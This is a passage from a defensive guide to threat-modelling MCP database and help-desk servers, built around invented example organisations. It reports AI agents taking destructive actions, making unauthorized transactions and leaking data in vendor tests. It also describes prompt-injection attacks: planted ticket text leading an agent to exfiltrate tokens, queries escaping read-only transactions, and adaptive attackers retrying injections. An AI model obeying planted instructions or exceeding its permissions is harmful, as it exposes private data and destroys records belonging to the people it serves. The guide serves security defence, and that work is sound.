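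Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, points out that this one server supplied the whole lethal trifecta. The tokens were the private data, the ticket was the untrusted content, and the reply was the way to send the data out. All three went through a tool for running queries. A matrix with one row per tool, like the help desk's, would show that the danger exists but not which tables it comes from. For a database server, it is more useful to give each table a row and mark whether outsiders can write to it and whether they can read it. In the bicycle shop, outsiders can both write to and read `support_messages`.

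Gaire and colleagues list the case as an incident, but nobody is known to have lost data this way. They note that the theft would have been detectable because normal support work never opens the tokens table. An alert on any read of `api_keys` would give the bicycle shop a chance to notice a similar theft.

### Supabase's response and current guidance

A Supabase engineer first replied on the forum Hacker News. Supabase had already begun wrapping query results in warnings to the model not to follow instructions in the results, which the engineer described as only a mitigation. The engineer also promised finer permissions for access tokens, and complained that General Analysis had neither followed Supabase's disclosure process nor answered its messages.

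Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) acknowledged that the warnings, and experiments with models that look for dangerous content, had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. Its main advice was to "never connect AI agents directly to production data", meaning the live data that customers depend on. It also said that no Supabase customer had reported a leak through MCP.

Supabase disputed the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security, arguing that the policies remain fully enforced and that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. Supabase is right about how Postgres works, but the distinction makes no practical difference to the owner of the tokens, because no policy limited what the agent could read.

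Supabase now hosts the server itself, and its Supabase setup guide, in a version from May 2026, still says that the server is for development and testing. It recommends the following:

- Use a development database with invented or disguised records.
- Don't give the server to customers, because it acts with the developer's permissions.
- If real data is unavoidable, turn on read-only mode.
- Limit the server to one project, and switch off groups of tools that nobody needs.
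- Keep manual approval on in the host, and read each call before accepting it.

Invented records solve the problem for a developer building an application, but the product manager is asking about real sales, so the bicycle shop has to rely on the remaining advice.

The analyst should check the web address in the host's settings, because it sets the server's limits. According to the Supabase code repository, an address without a project identifier gives the server access to every project. The dashboard fills in the recommended options, but someone who copies the plain address gets neither the project limit nor read-only mode. Read-only mode runs queries as a read-only database user and disables 11 other tools that make changes. The analyst still has to log in and check which rows that user can read.

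In October 2026, Supabase introduced a different design for companies that want customers to use their app through an AI assistant. *Give your Supabase app its own MCP server* (Barroso, Richardson and Fletcher, 2026) explains that every tool call runs as the signed-in user, so the row-level policies apply and the tools need no `service_role` key. The developer also writes narrow tools, such as one that lists up to 20 of the user's unfinished tasks.

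With this design, the attacker in the demonstration could not have obtained the tokens through a support agent's session, which had no access to that table. But support agents can read other customers' tickets and reply to the attacker's, so a hostile ticket could still lead the model to copy one customer's complaint into another's thread. Row-level permissions would have made the leak much smaller, but they would not have removed any part of the trifecta.

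### Three meanings of "read-only"

A vendor who calls a database server read-only may mean any of three things:

| What enforces the limit | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The server's check of the query text | The server refuses queries that don't begin with `SELECT`, the command for reading, or that contain forbidden commands | A query contains a second command, or one missing from the list |
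| A read-only transaction | The server opens a transaction in which Postgres refuses changes | The query ends the transaction |
| The role's permissions | Postgres refuses changes because the role has no grant for them | Someone adds a grant, or a function acts with its owner's permissions |

Only the last of these is independent of the MCP server's code. Anthropic's example server for Postgres relied on a read-only transaction, and Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) shows how this protection failed. For each tool call, the server opened the transaction, ran the model's query and rolled it back. An ordinary attempt to delete a table produced an error.

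But the server's database library accepted several commands in one string, so a query could end the transaction and then make changes outside it. When the server later tried to cancel the transaction, it could not undo those changes. In Datadog's demonstration, one tool call deleted every table.

A researcher reported the flaw eight days after the server's release in November 2024, and Datadog found it independently the following spring. Anthropic fixed the code on 29 May 2025 and archived the server the same day. The package that people install remained unpatched and still had about 21,000 downloads a week in August 2025. Zed Industries published a copy with Datadog's fix, which allows only one command per call and opens a new connection each time.

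If the server had logged in with a role that lacked write permission, the query would still have escaped the transaction, but it would have failed because Postgres checks the role's grants. Datadog recommends such a role but found one attack it doesn't prevent. The server reused connections, and a query could change the settings of its connection. An attacker could set a one-millisecond time limit, and other people's queries would then fail until the server replaced that connection.

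Amazon's Postgres MCP server relied on a list of forbidden commands, and in September 2026 Amazon disclosed that the list was incomplete. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) calls a dedicated role with minimal privileges the "strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit on every query. For read-only use, it advises granting only permission to connect, use the relevant schemas (groups of tables) and read data. Another AWS bulletin (2026) describes a flaw in the same server's default read-only mode that could do harm only if the role was a superuser or had a special permission to run programs on the database's machine.

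Hildebrand (2026), in *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, found vulnerabilities in 18 of 19 supposedly read-only servers, each within 30 minutes. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate for all such servers, but the result is a good reason to treat "read-only" in a product description as unproven. The analyst can test the claim by logging in directly to the database with the server's own role and trying to change a row in a test table.

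### What a read-only query can still do

A role without write permission prevents the model from directly adding, changing or deleting rows, but the model can still read private data, which can then leave through another server or the host. Willison is right that read-only mode would have removed the route by which data left in the Supabase demonstration, since the model could not have written the reply. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern, even in read-only mode.

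A query can also overload the database. If the model tries to match orders with complaints but leaves out the condition that links them, Postgres has to pair each of 300,000 orders with each of 120,000 messages, making 36 billion pairs. The website may slow down for every customer while the query runs. This can easily happen by accident. Node.js Security's *How to Mitigate SQL Bypass in MCP Servers* lists denial of service among the risks. *Best practices for AI agents*, from the database company TigerData, suggests connecting the agent to a read replica, a copy that follows the main database, so that its queries don't slow the original.

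Functions are easier to overlook. A query that begins with `SELECT` can call a function, and some functions run with the permissions of whoever created them. If the shop has a `cancel_order` function that works this way, a role that can't change the `orders` table could still cancel an order by calling it. Postgres lets every role call a new function by default, so the analyst has to look for such functions even if nobody granted access to them.

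A read-only transaction would block `cancel_order`, because Postgres rejects ordinary changes to tables inside one, even when a function makes them. The role's permissions still apply if a query escapes the transaction, so it makes sense to use both. Neither reliably stops a function that acts outside the database, such as one that sends a web request, so the action table should list any such function as a way out.

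Other functions read files on the machine that runs the database. In September 2026, the news site Forkast reported that queries could call these functions even when the server Postgres MCP Pro was in restricted mode. The recommended workaround was again to use a role without the relevant permission.

### Akamai's review of official servers

The security company Akamai built an AI-supported program to examine about 300 official MCP servers. It looked at how they log in to their back ends, what permissions they use and how they send commands. In 2026 it published flaws in three database servers:

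| Server | Class of flaw | What went wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris | SQL injection | The server checked the query but not the input that names the database, which it added to the front of the query | Apache issued a patch in December 2025 |
| Apache Pinot | Missing authentication, with a weak query check | Anyone who could reach the server over HTTP could run queries, and the server checked only that they began with `SELECT` | StarTree, the developer, added an optional login in October 2025, but the weak check remained |
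| Alibaba RDS | Information disclosure without authentication | Anyone who could reach one component could search stored descriptions of the tables | Alibaba decided not to fix it |

The Doris flaw is the most instructive for an analyst because the server already had several controls in place. It verified each user's login, assigned a clearance level and validated the query. But the validator checked only the first part of the finished text, so an attacker could bypass the controls by putting commands in the database name. Tests of a database server should therefore cover every input, including those that look like simple labels.

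The Pinot flaw required no prompt injection and received the maximum severity score of 10.0. The Alibaba flaw could reveal table names and structure, which would help an attacker decide what to look for. These table descriptions were in a separate search index, a copy that the data inventory should list alongside the database.

Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem. Three out of roughly 300 is not evidence that most official servers have such flaws, although a largely automated review could have missed some. Hildebrand's much higher figure covers only servers advertised as read-only, and he was trying to bypass that restriction.

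### Three configurations for the same question

The shop could connect its server with an administrative key, a read-only role for all six tables, or a read-only role for only three views. A view is a stored query that looks like a table. Here the views contain the 200 products, each product's monthly sales for the past year (2,400 rows), and the number of complaints about each product per month over the same period (2,400 rows).

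By default, a Postgres view reads the tables behind it with its owner's permissions, so the role needs no access to `orders` or `support_messages`. The views' definitions determine what the model can read, and the shop should review any change to them. Some database servers support this approach directly. For example, Microsoft (2026) describes a SQL server for MCP that exposes only the tables, views and procedures its operator has listed.

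The middle column applies if the row-level policies let the role read every row. The last two columns also depend on the role being unable to call functions with harmful side effects.

| | Administrative key | Read-only role on all tables | Read-only role on three views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows it can read | 500,275 | 500,275 | 5,000, all product details or monthly totals |
| Rows about individual customers | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
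| Keys to other services | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Existing rows it can change or delete | 500,275 | 0 | 0 |
| Private data | Customers, salaries, keys and sales | The same | Sales and complaint totals |
| Text written by customers | Profiles, delivery notes and messages | The same | None |
| Way out inside the database | A reply that a customer can read | None | None |
| Harm from a misread request | The model deletes customers it takes for duplicates | A heavy query slows the website | The same, though the product manager may also misread a total |

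The read-only role on all tables prevents the deletion and blocks the attack route General Analysis used, but customers' text and private records still enter the same conversation. If the host loads images from URLs the model writes, an attacker could still use a complaint to extract the 15 keys.

The three views answer the product manager's question without that risk, but they can't explain why customers complain about a product. A fourth view containing the messages could, even with the customers' names removed, but it would again expose the model to text that any customer can write.

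## Ranking the misuse cases and finding the worst plausible one

A threat model of one server may produce a dozen misuse cases. The team needs to know which to deal with first and which is the worst plausible one. The example here is the housing association's help desk, and all its numbers are invented.

### What counts as plausible

A misuse case is plausible if it meets three conditions:

1. The data inventory and the action table permit every step.
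2. Someone has shown that each step is possible, on this system or a similar one.
3. Someone could gain by it, or an ordinary error could cause it.

A hostile email that leads the assistant to empty the association's bank account fails the first condition, because none of the twelve tools can make a payment and the server's credential doesn't give access to the account. The case would need another look if someone connected a payments server to the same host.

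The second condition applies to each step, not to the whole path. It is enough that models have followed planted text, that `get_tenant` returns addresses, and that `reply_to_ticket` sends email, even if nobody has stolen an address from this particular help desk. The leaks that Zhao and colleagues produced with older models are evidence that a step is possible, but not of how likely it is today. If the evidence comes from another system, the team should repeat the step in a test account before naming the case as its worst plausible misuse, because the team's own host may block the call.

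Some misuse cases depend on a step that nobody has tried. These cases belong on a list of things to test, because dropping them would leave out every new kind of attack.

For the third condition, the gain can be money, information or revenge. Data can also leak through ordinary errors, without an attacker, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows. Testers placed models in realistic workplace applications with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Each task had a safe solution. Even with its default instructions about when to ask for confirmation, GPT-6 Astra had a data leak rate of 4.5% and an unauthorized transaction rate of 4.3%. OpenAI made the tests difficult on purpose, so these are not the rates for normal office work.

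None of the three conditions depends on how likely a case is, so rare disasters stay on the list. A manager might ask the assistant to clear out old tickets, and the model might permanently delete 5,000 of them, including evidence in disputes over damp. GPT-6 Astra took no destructive action in OpenAI's tests, but its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took destructive actions at a rate of 2.9% without the confirmation instructions, which is enough to make the deletion plausible.

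### Estimating impact

Impact depends mostly on how many records the path can reach, how sensitive they are, whether anyone can undo the harm, and how long it would take to notice. The first three come from the data inventory and the action table, and the last comes from the misuse case. The number of records also depends on whether the case involves a prompt injection or a stolen token.

| Misuse case | Records | Sensitivity | Can anyone undo it? | When would anyone notice? | Impact |
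|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger gets a tenant's new address | 1 | Very high: the tenant may be hiding from the stranger | No | Perhaps never | Severe |
| The model deletes old tickets | 5,000 | High: complaints and evidence | Only from a backup | Within weeks, when someone looks for one | Serious |
| The model closes unfinished repairs | 300 | Low | Yes, but the repairs come late | Within days, when tenants complain | Moderate |

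The bands are minor, moderate, serious and severe. A case is severe if it could endanger a person or the organisation's survival. The team sets the band by judgment and writes the reason beside it. Multiplying the columns would wrongly rank the single address below 5,000 old tickets.

The time it takes to notice misuse matters because the misuse can repeat. If the assistant leaks one tenant's address a week and nobody notices for three months, about 13 tenants are affected.

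### Estimating likelihood

For a case that starts with hostile text, a rough estimate is the product of four numbers:

incidents per year = documents read × share that are hostile × share of those the model obeys × share that no person stops

Suppose the assistant reads 120,000 emails and attachments a year, 1 in 100,000 is hostile, the model follows the instructions in 5% of the hostile ones, and nobody checks its replies. That gives 120,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.06 incidents a year, or one about every 17 years. The calculation is only illustrative, and some inputs are much weaker than others.

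The association can easily count its documents, but its estimate of the share that are hostile is close to a guess. It could search a month's 10,000 documents for instructions addressed to an AI. Even if it found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of documents searched. At that rate, 36 hostile documents would arrive each year, whereas the estimate above assumes 1.2.

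The same rule applies to tests of the model. If all of 50 attacks in a test account fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, assuming the attempts are independent and resemble what a real attacker would send. To support a claim that the rate is at most 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 failed attacks with no successes.

Whether a person would stop the call depends on the host and on that person's habits. Most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined had no approval step by default. Where a host has one, the team can measure how often staff stop harmful calls by mixing ten into a day of ordinary calls in a practice system and counting how many are rejected.

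The estimate for accidents starts instead with how often someone makes a request that the model could misread. If managers make 50 vague requests a year about whole groups of tickets, and the model wrongly closes repairs after 1% of them, that is 0.5 incidents a year.

### How well current models resist prompt injection

System cards, the reports developers publish with each new model, are the best source on how often a model follows planted instructions. Several now use the same benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The benchmark consists of attacks from public competitions that worked on several models, replayed against agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer screen. An attack succeeds if it makes the agent do something harmful, such as leaking private data or moving money.

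Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra both appeared in early September and used almost the same number of attacks, 1,804 and 1,810:

| Model | Succeeds in one attempt | Succeeds within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | Anthropic |
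| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not given | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 27.0% | OpenAI |

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the kind of task. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer screen, 0.3% when it wrote code, and 0.0% when it called tools. Using an MCP server is closest to calling tools.

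Newer models continue the trend, but the choice of model still matters a great deal. In December, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such results. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, did worst at 94.3%. A company that hosts its own model to keep its data private may therefore be accepting a much higher risk of prompt injection.

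These figures go out of date as the attacks change. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gave Opus 5 an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. In September, after Gray Swan added new attacks, Opus 5's rate was 4.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's had risen from 20.0% to 27.0%. The September test also sent some of the requests for Anthropic's models to an older model, as Anthropic's products do. So Fable 5.1's 1.0% in September doesn't show that it is safer than Gemini 4 Argon, which had a rate of 2.3% in December.

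Some of the best results also depend on the host. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios when Opus 5 ran as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software. In a similar test in September, attacks on the same model succeeded in none of 110 scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards on, and in 2.09% of attempts with them off. A team that uses the model through another company's host can't assume it has those safeguards.

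### Attackers who retry and adapt

A low success rate per attempt offers less protection than it seems to, because a stranger can send the help desk as many emails as they like. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is about 66% (1 − 0.7³). At 5% per attempt, 20 emails give a 64% chance.

Real attempts are not independent, and repeating them raises the chance of success less than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% with ten and 99% with 100. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, VentureBeat reported 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, where the formula predicts practically 100%. Repetition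 probably helps less because attacks succeed quickly in some situations and almost never in others, so most later attempts are made in the hard ones.

An attacker who learns from failures can do much better. Gray Swan's program Shade is an automated attacker that improves through training. Anthropic reports what happened when a new, stronger version attacked its models in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each:

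| Model, with extended reasoning | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | The same with a scanner for injected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the fixed attacks in July but far worse here, so a benchmark of known attacks may not even rank the models correctly. The scanner blocked most of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1, but an attacker with 200 attempts still got through in nearly every scenario.

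In this test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded only when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place. A filter for cybersecurity misuse sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging about the newer model, but a team that uses it gets both models, so the threat model should record which one answers when a filter intervenes.

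Anthropic considers the test much harsher than real conditions because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up, and repeated attempts may attract attention. That is a fair reason not to put 56.87% into the formula, but it is weaker for a well-known server, because an attacker can connect Google's Drive server to the same model in their own account and practise there unnoticed. On the help desk, the assistant's replies also show the stranger which wording came closest.

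OpenAI trains its own automated attacker. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to reveal much. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own test, but Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

A sensible approach is to try several values for the model's obedience, for example 0.1%, 5% and 50%, and see whether the decision changes.

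### How the ranking moves

The table below varies one input at a time for the leaked-address case. The middle column treats hostile documents as random arrivals. The last column assumes one determined outsider, such as a tenant's violent former partner, who sends 20 emails. Its figures come from the independence formula, so they are probably too high for someone who only repeats known attacks and may be too low for someone who adapts.

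| Input that changes | Random hostile text: incidents a year | One stranger, 20 emails: chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 documents is hostile | 0.6 | 64% |
| The model obeys 0.1% | 0.0012 | 2% |
| The model obeys 50% | 0.6 | Almost 100% |
| Staff stop nine harmful replies in ten | 0.006 | About 10% |

The two columns can differ greatly. If the association houses people who have fled violence, the last column is the relevant one, and "once in 17 years" would be very misleading.

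With the original inputs, the wrongly closed repairs are the most likely of the three cases, at 0.5 incidents a year. If the team multiplied impact by likelihood, these repairs might rank first, and the team could overlook the leaked address. Ranking by impact first, then by likelihood within each impact band, is better. A likely but moderate case can still get an early fix if the fix takes little work.

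The leaked address is then the worst plausible misuse, and it remains so for every row of the table because none of those changes makes the address less sensitive or the email retractable. The person who approves the connection may well accept the risk with a better model, but should still see this misuse case.

Facts about the deployment can change the ranking more than a better success rate does. If the association has never tested its backup, the deletion may be severe too, since the lost tickets could include the only record of a dangerous boiler. If staff have successfully restored the backup, the deletion would be moderate. If `get_tenant` stopped returning addresses and no other tool returned them, the leak would fail the first condition of plausibility and come off the list.

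### Huang and colleagues' DREAD scores

Some teams prefer to score threats with a formula. DREAD, which Microsoft developed, rates each threat for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In their March 2026 study, Huang and colleagues used it to score all 57 threats they had found with STRIDE, including 19 for the server. They rated each factor from 0 to 10 and added the ratings, so the maximum is 50. A total of 40 or more counts as critical, 25 to 39 as high, 11 to 24 as medium, and anything lower as low.

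| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Command injection | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 47.5 |
| Tool poisoning | 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 46.5 |
| Overbroad permissions | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| Data theft across code repositories | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 18.5 |

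Huang and colleagues call tool poisoning the highest-risk vector and chose it for their experiments, although two other threats score higher. Five of the seven clients they tested did not check tool descriptions. A team whose server comes from an unfamiliar publisher should therefore assume that a poisoned description would reach the model, unless a test of its own host shows otherwise.

Huang and colleagues also conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their experiment can't establish this, because six of the seven clients ran the same model. Zhao and colleagues tested a different kind of attack, varying both the client and the model, and found that the model mattered more.

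The scores are harder to rely on. Huang and colleagues based them on their own understanding and a published list of 25 MCP vulnerabilities, and closely related threats got very different scores. Ordinary tool poisoning gets 46.5, but an "advanced" form gets 21.5. Data theft across repositories gets zero for reproducibility, meaning "difficult or impossible", yet Willison's example of the lethal trifecta was this kind of theft through GitHub's server.

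The low score for overbroad permissions is the most misleading one for someone threat-modelling a single server. Excess permissions do no harm on their own, but they determine how much damage a prompt injection can do. DREAD doesn't capture this connection because it scores each threat separately, whereas a misuse case includes the hostile text and the permission in one path.

DREAD also handles the sensitivity of data poorly. On this study's scale, disclosing information scores 5 for damage, however private the information is, and a threat to individual users scores 2.5 for affected users. The leaked address could therefore score at most 37.5, even with full marks in the other categories, which is too low to count as critical. Huang and colleagues give denial of service 42.5, so a help desk going offline for a morning would rank above a violent man learning where his former partner lives.

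Simple bands avoid this because they involve no averaging that could hide a severe impact. They are also quicker and don't suggest a precision that the inputs lack. Two analysts may choose different bands for the same case, but a formula doesn't remove such disagreements either. Published scores for the flaw in Anthropic's Slack server ranged from 5.3 to 9.3. With bands, the written reason at least shows what the analysts disagree about.

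DREAD is more useful for a catalogue of 57 threats than for a dozen misuse cases on one server. Before choosing a band, the team would still benefit from asking DREAD's questions about how many people a case affects and how easily an attacker could repeat it. Discoverability deserves less weight, because a low rating lowers the total for a flaw that a determined attacker may find anyway.

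## Restricting the server, deciding whether to connect it and reviewing it after changes

Blocking any one step of a misuse case stops it, but some steps are easier to block than others. In the leaked-address case, the housing association can control what `get_tenant` returns and where replies go, but it can't stop strangers from emailing its help desk or rely on the model to ignore what they write.

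### Matching restrictions to steps

The table starts with the restrictions that depend least on the model, the staff and the server's own code.

| Restriction | Step it breaks | Does it hold if the model follows planted text? | Does it hold if an attacker takes over the server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower scopes or a weaker account | Reading the data or making the change | Yes | Yes |
| Blocked outbound traffic | Sending data to an outside address | Yes | Yes, if a separate firewall does the blocking |
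| A sandbox | Opening other files on the machine | Yes | Yes, unless the attacker escapes from it |
| Fewer tools | Any step that needs a missing tool | Yes, if the server refuses the call | No |
| Fixed recipients | Sending data to the attacker | Yes, if the server or back end enforces them | Only if the back end enforces them |
| Drafts in place of sending | Sending data or a false message | Partly: a person still has to send the draft | Only if the account can't send |
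| Approval prompts | Any call that the person rejects | Partly: the person has to notice | No |
| Injection filters and instructions to the model | Following the planted text | Not reliably | No |
| Logs and alerts | None, but they can shorten the harm | Yes | Only if another system stores them |

Giving the server an account with fewer permissions is usually the best first restriction, because the back end refuses a forbidden request no matter who sends it. The Model Context Protocol security guidance recommends giving a token only a few low-risk scopes at first. When a tool needs more, the server refuses the call and names the missing scope, and the user decides whether to grant it. The guidance also recommends that clients keep their earlier scopes when they request new ones, so a token can gain scopes with every new task. Someone should periodically compare the token's scopes with those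 that were approved.

Scopes are sometimes too coarse to separate reading from writing. GitHub's June 2026 documentation for its official MCP server lists the same `repo` scope for the tool that lists issues and the tool that creates or changes them (GitHub, 2026). A team that only needs to read issues can turn on the server's read-only mode, which removes every write tool, including any that the settings request by name. This stops a prompt injection from changing an issue through the server, but someone who steals the token could still change one. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, only about 17% of users turn this mode on.

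A team can also restrict what the model reads. GitHub (2025) introduced a "lockdown mode" that returns content from public repositories only if its author has permission to change the code. This removes most text by strangers, but also their bug reports, so it suits a team that uses the assistant to work on its own code rather than to answer the public.

For a local server, *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* recommends a container with a read-only file system, a short list of network addresses it may contact, and none of the host machine's credentials or environment variables. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox also doesn't limit what the server can do in the back-end systems it connects to. If a server in a container can contact the help desk with a powerful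 account, it can still delete every ticket.

### What approval prompts catch

An approval prompt lets a person stop an action the model has chosen before it runs, and that person may know something no rule contains, such as that a tenant has moved. People do stop some harmful calls, but far fewer than a threat model might assume.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task in a practice environment. Partway through, one of the usual permission prompts showed a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

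Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, got better results from 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were unsafe. The volunteers saw one of four designs:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
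| The exact inputs of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's original instructions and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The volunteers had good reason to stay alert, because their only job was to judge requests and half of the requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were doing another task and saw one dangerous prompt among many harmless ones, which is closer to office work. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own data.

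If help desk staff caught only 13.6% of harmful replies, the stranger who sends 20 emails would have about a 59% chance of getting an address, compared with 64% if nobody checked.

More information helped in the volunteers' study, but even the best design let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and the advantage of the consequence statement over the full history could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues explain why a prompt that shows only the next call can't be enough. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the model to copy the individual invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are fine, and the only sign of trouble is in the earlier step that copied the rows.

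People stop reading prompts partly because there are so many. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Most permission requests are probably harmless, and people may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but the gap suggests that they read plans more closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a host shouldn't treat it as a sign of growing trust.

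Other users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, for example by showing the command that starts a script but not what the script does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that an "always allow" button silently widens what the user has approved.

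A prompt is therefore worth having for an action that is rare, hard to undo and understandable to the person who sees the prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) groups permissions by everyday consequences: spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information. The team can use these groups to list candidates for prompts and count how often each action occurs. Help desk staff send 1,200 replies a week, and nobody would read 1,200 prompts. Repairs costing more than £500 come up about three times a week, so a prompt that shows the job, price and address has a fair chance of getting attention.

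Some hosts are replacing most prompts with an automated check of each call. Anthropic reports that its check blocked 89% of the commands that its testers saw. In a separate trial, the check missed 7% of synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, even after improvements. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but the advantage over the testers is too large to dismiss. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In October 2026 it announced that this check would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans, so a team that relies on prompts should make sure its host still shows them.

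### Where existing defences cluster

A team could also buy or install a product that defends MCP connections. *MCP-DPT* assesses 13 of these products against 49 kinds of attack, and assigns each attack to the part of the system that could stop it first. It counts an attack as covered if a product is in a position to detect, block or limit it, even if no one has measured how well the product does so.

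| Where the defence has to act | Best coverage by any one product |
|---|---|
| Registries and the supply chain | 100% |
| The MCP server | 50% |
| The network connection | 50% |
| The model | 44% |
| The host | 38% |
| The client | 36% |

The network figure makes most of the products look better than they are, because ten of the 13 provide no network coverage. The supply-chain figure is doubtful because the paper is inconsistent. Its summary gives ToolHive full coverage, but its attack-by-attack table shows no product covering all six supply-chain attacks, and its text lists the supply chain among the persistent gaps. The percentages are best read as a rough guide.

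Eleven of the 13 products cover tool poisoning, which a scanner can look for in a tool's description before anyone runs the server. None covers what the paper calls control-flow hijacking, in which planted text or misleading results redirect the model's sequence of tool calls. The stranger would use this attack to get the tenant's address, and a scanner might find nothing wrong with the help desk's server because `get_tenant` and `reply_to_ticket` both work as described.

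*MCP-DPT* concludes that defences are concentrated where tools are easiest to inspect, and recommends putting more effort into the host's checks, permissions and records. This advice suits the help desk, where the worst misuse cases call for narrower tools and an account with fewer permissions. The study doesn't score either of these measures because it compares products. A scanner would be sensible if the association installed servers from unfamiliar publishers.

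### One decision from start to finish

The association's own developer maintains the help desk server, and the association proposes these restrictions. As before, all the figures are invented.

- The server's account loses access to tenant records and old tickets, and can no longer delete tickets or send email.
- Tickets from 60 tenants who have fled violence go into a separate queue that the account can't open.
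- The developer removes `get_tenant`, `read_web_page` and `delete_ticket`, and replaces `reply_to_ticket` with a tool that saves a draft. An employee sends it from the help desk.
- The server returns the text of only the ticket that the employee has open. `list_tickets` returns just numbers and dates.
- `book_repair` accepts a job from a fixed list and no free text. The help desk adds the address itself, and an employee approves any job over £500.
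- The help desk refuses to close a ticket until the contractor has reported the repair as done.

| Misuse case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger gets a tenant's new address | Severe, with a chance of about 64% for a stranger who sends 20 emails | Possible only if an employee has written the address on the stranger's own ticket and someone sends it in a reply |
| The model deletes old tickets | Serious | The account can't do it |
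| The model closes unfinished repairs | Moderate, about once in two years | Possible only if the contractor's report is wrong |
| A false reply tells a tenant to pay rent to a fraudster | Serious | Possible only if an employee sends the draft |
| A thief copies the server's token | Severe: every tenant's record | Serious: about 300 open tickets |

The original server had 48 paths for stealing data. The restricted server has 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, because two tools can bring in a stranger's text, the same two return private data, and only the draft tool can carry data out. All four paths stay within one ticket and require an employee to send the draft. Given how people treat prompts, the association shouldn't expect staff to catch a bad draft very often. The address is safer mainly because the model no longer sees it.

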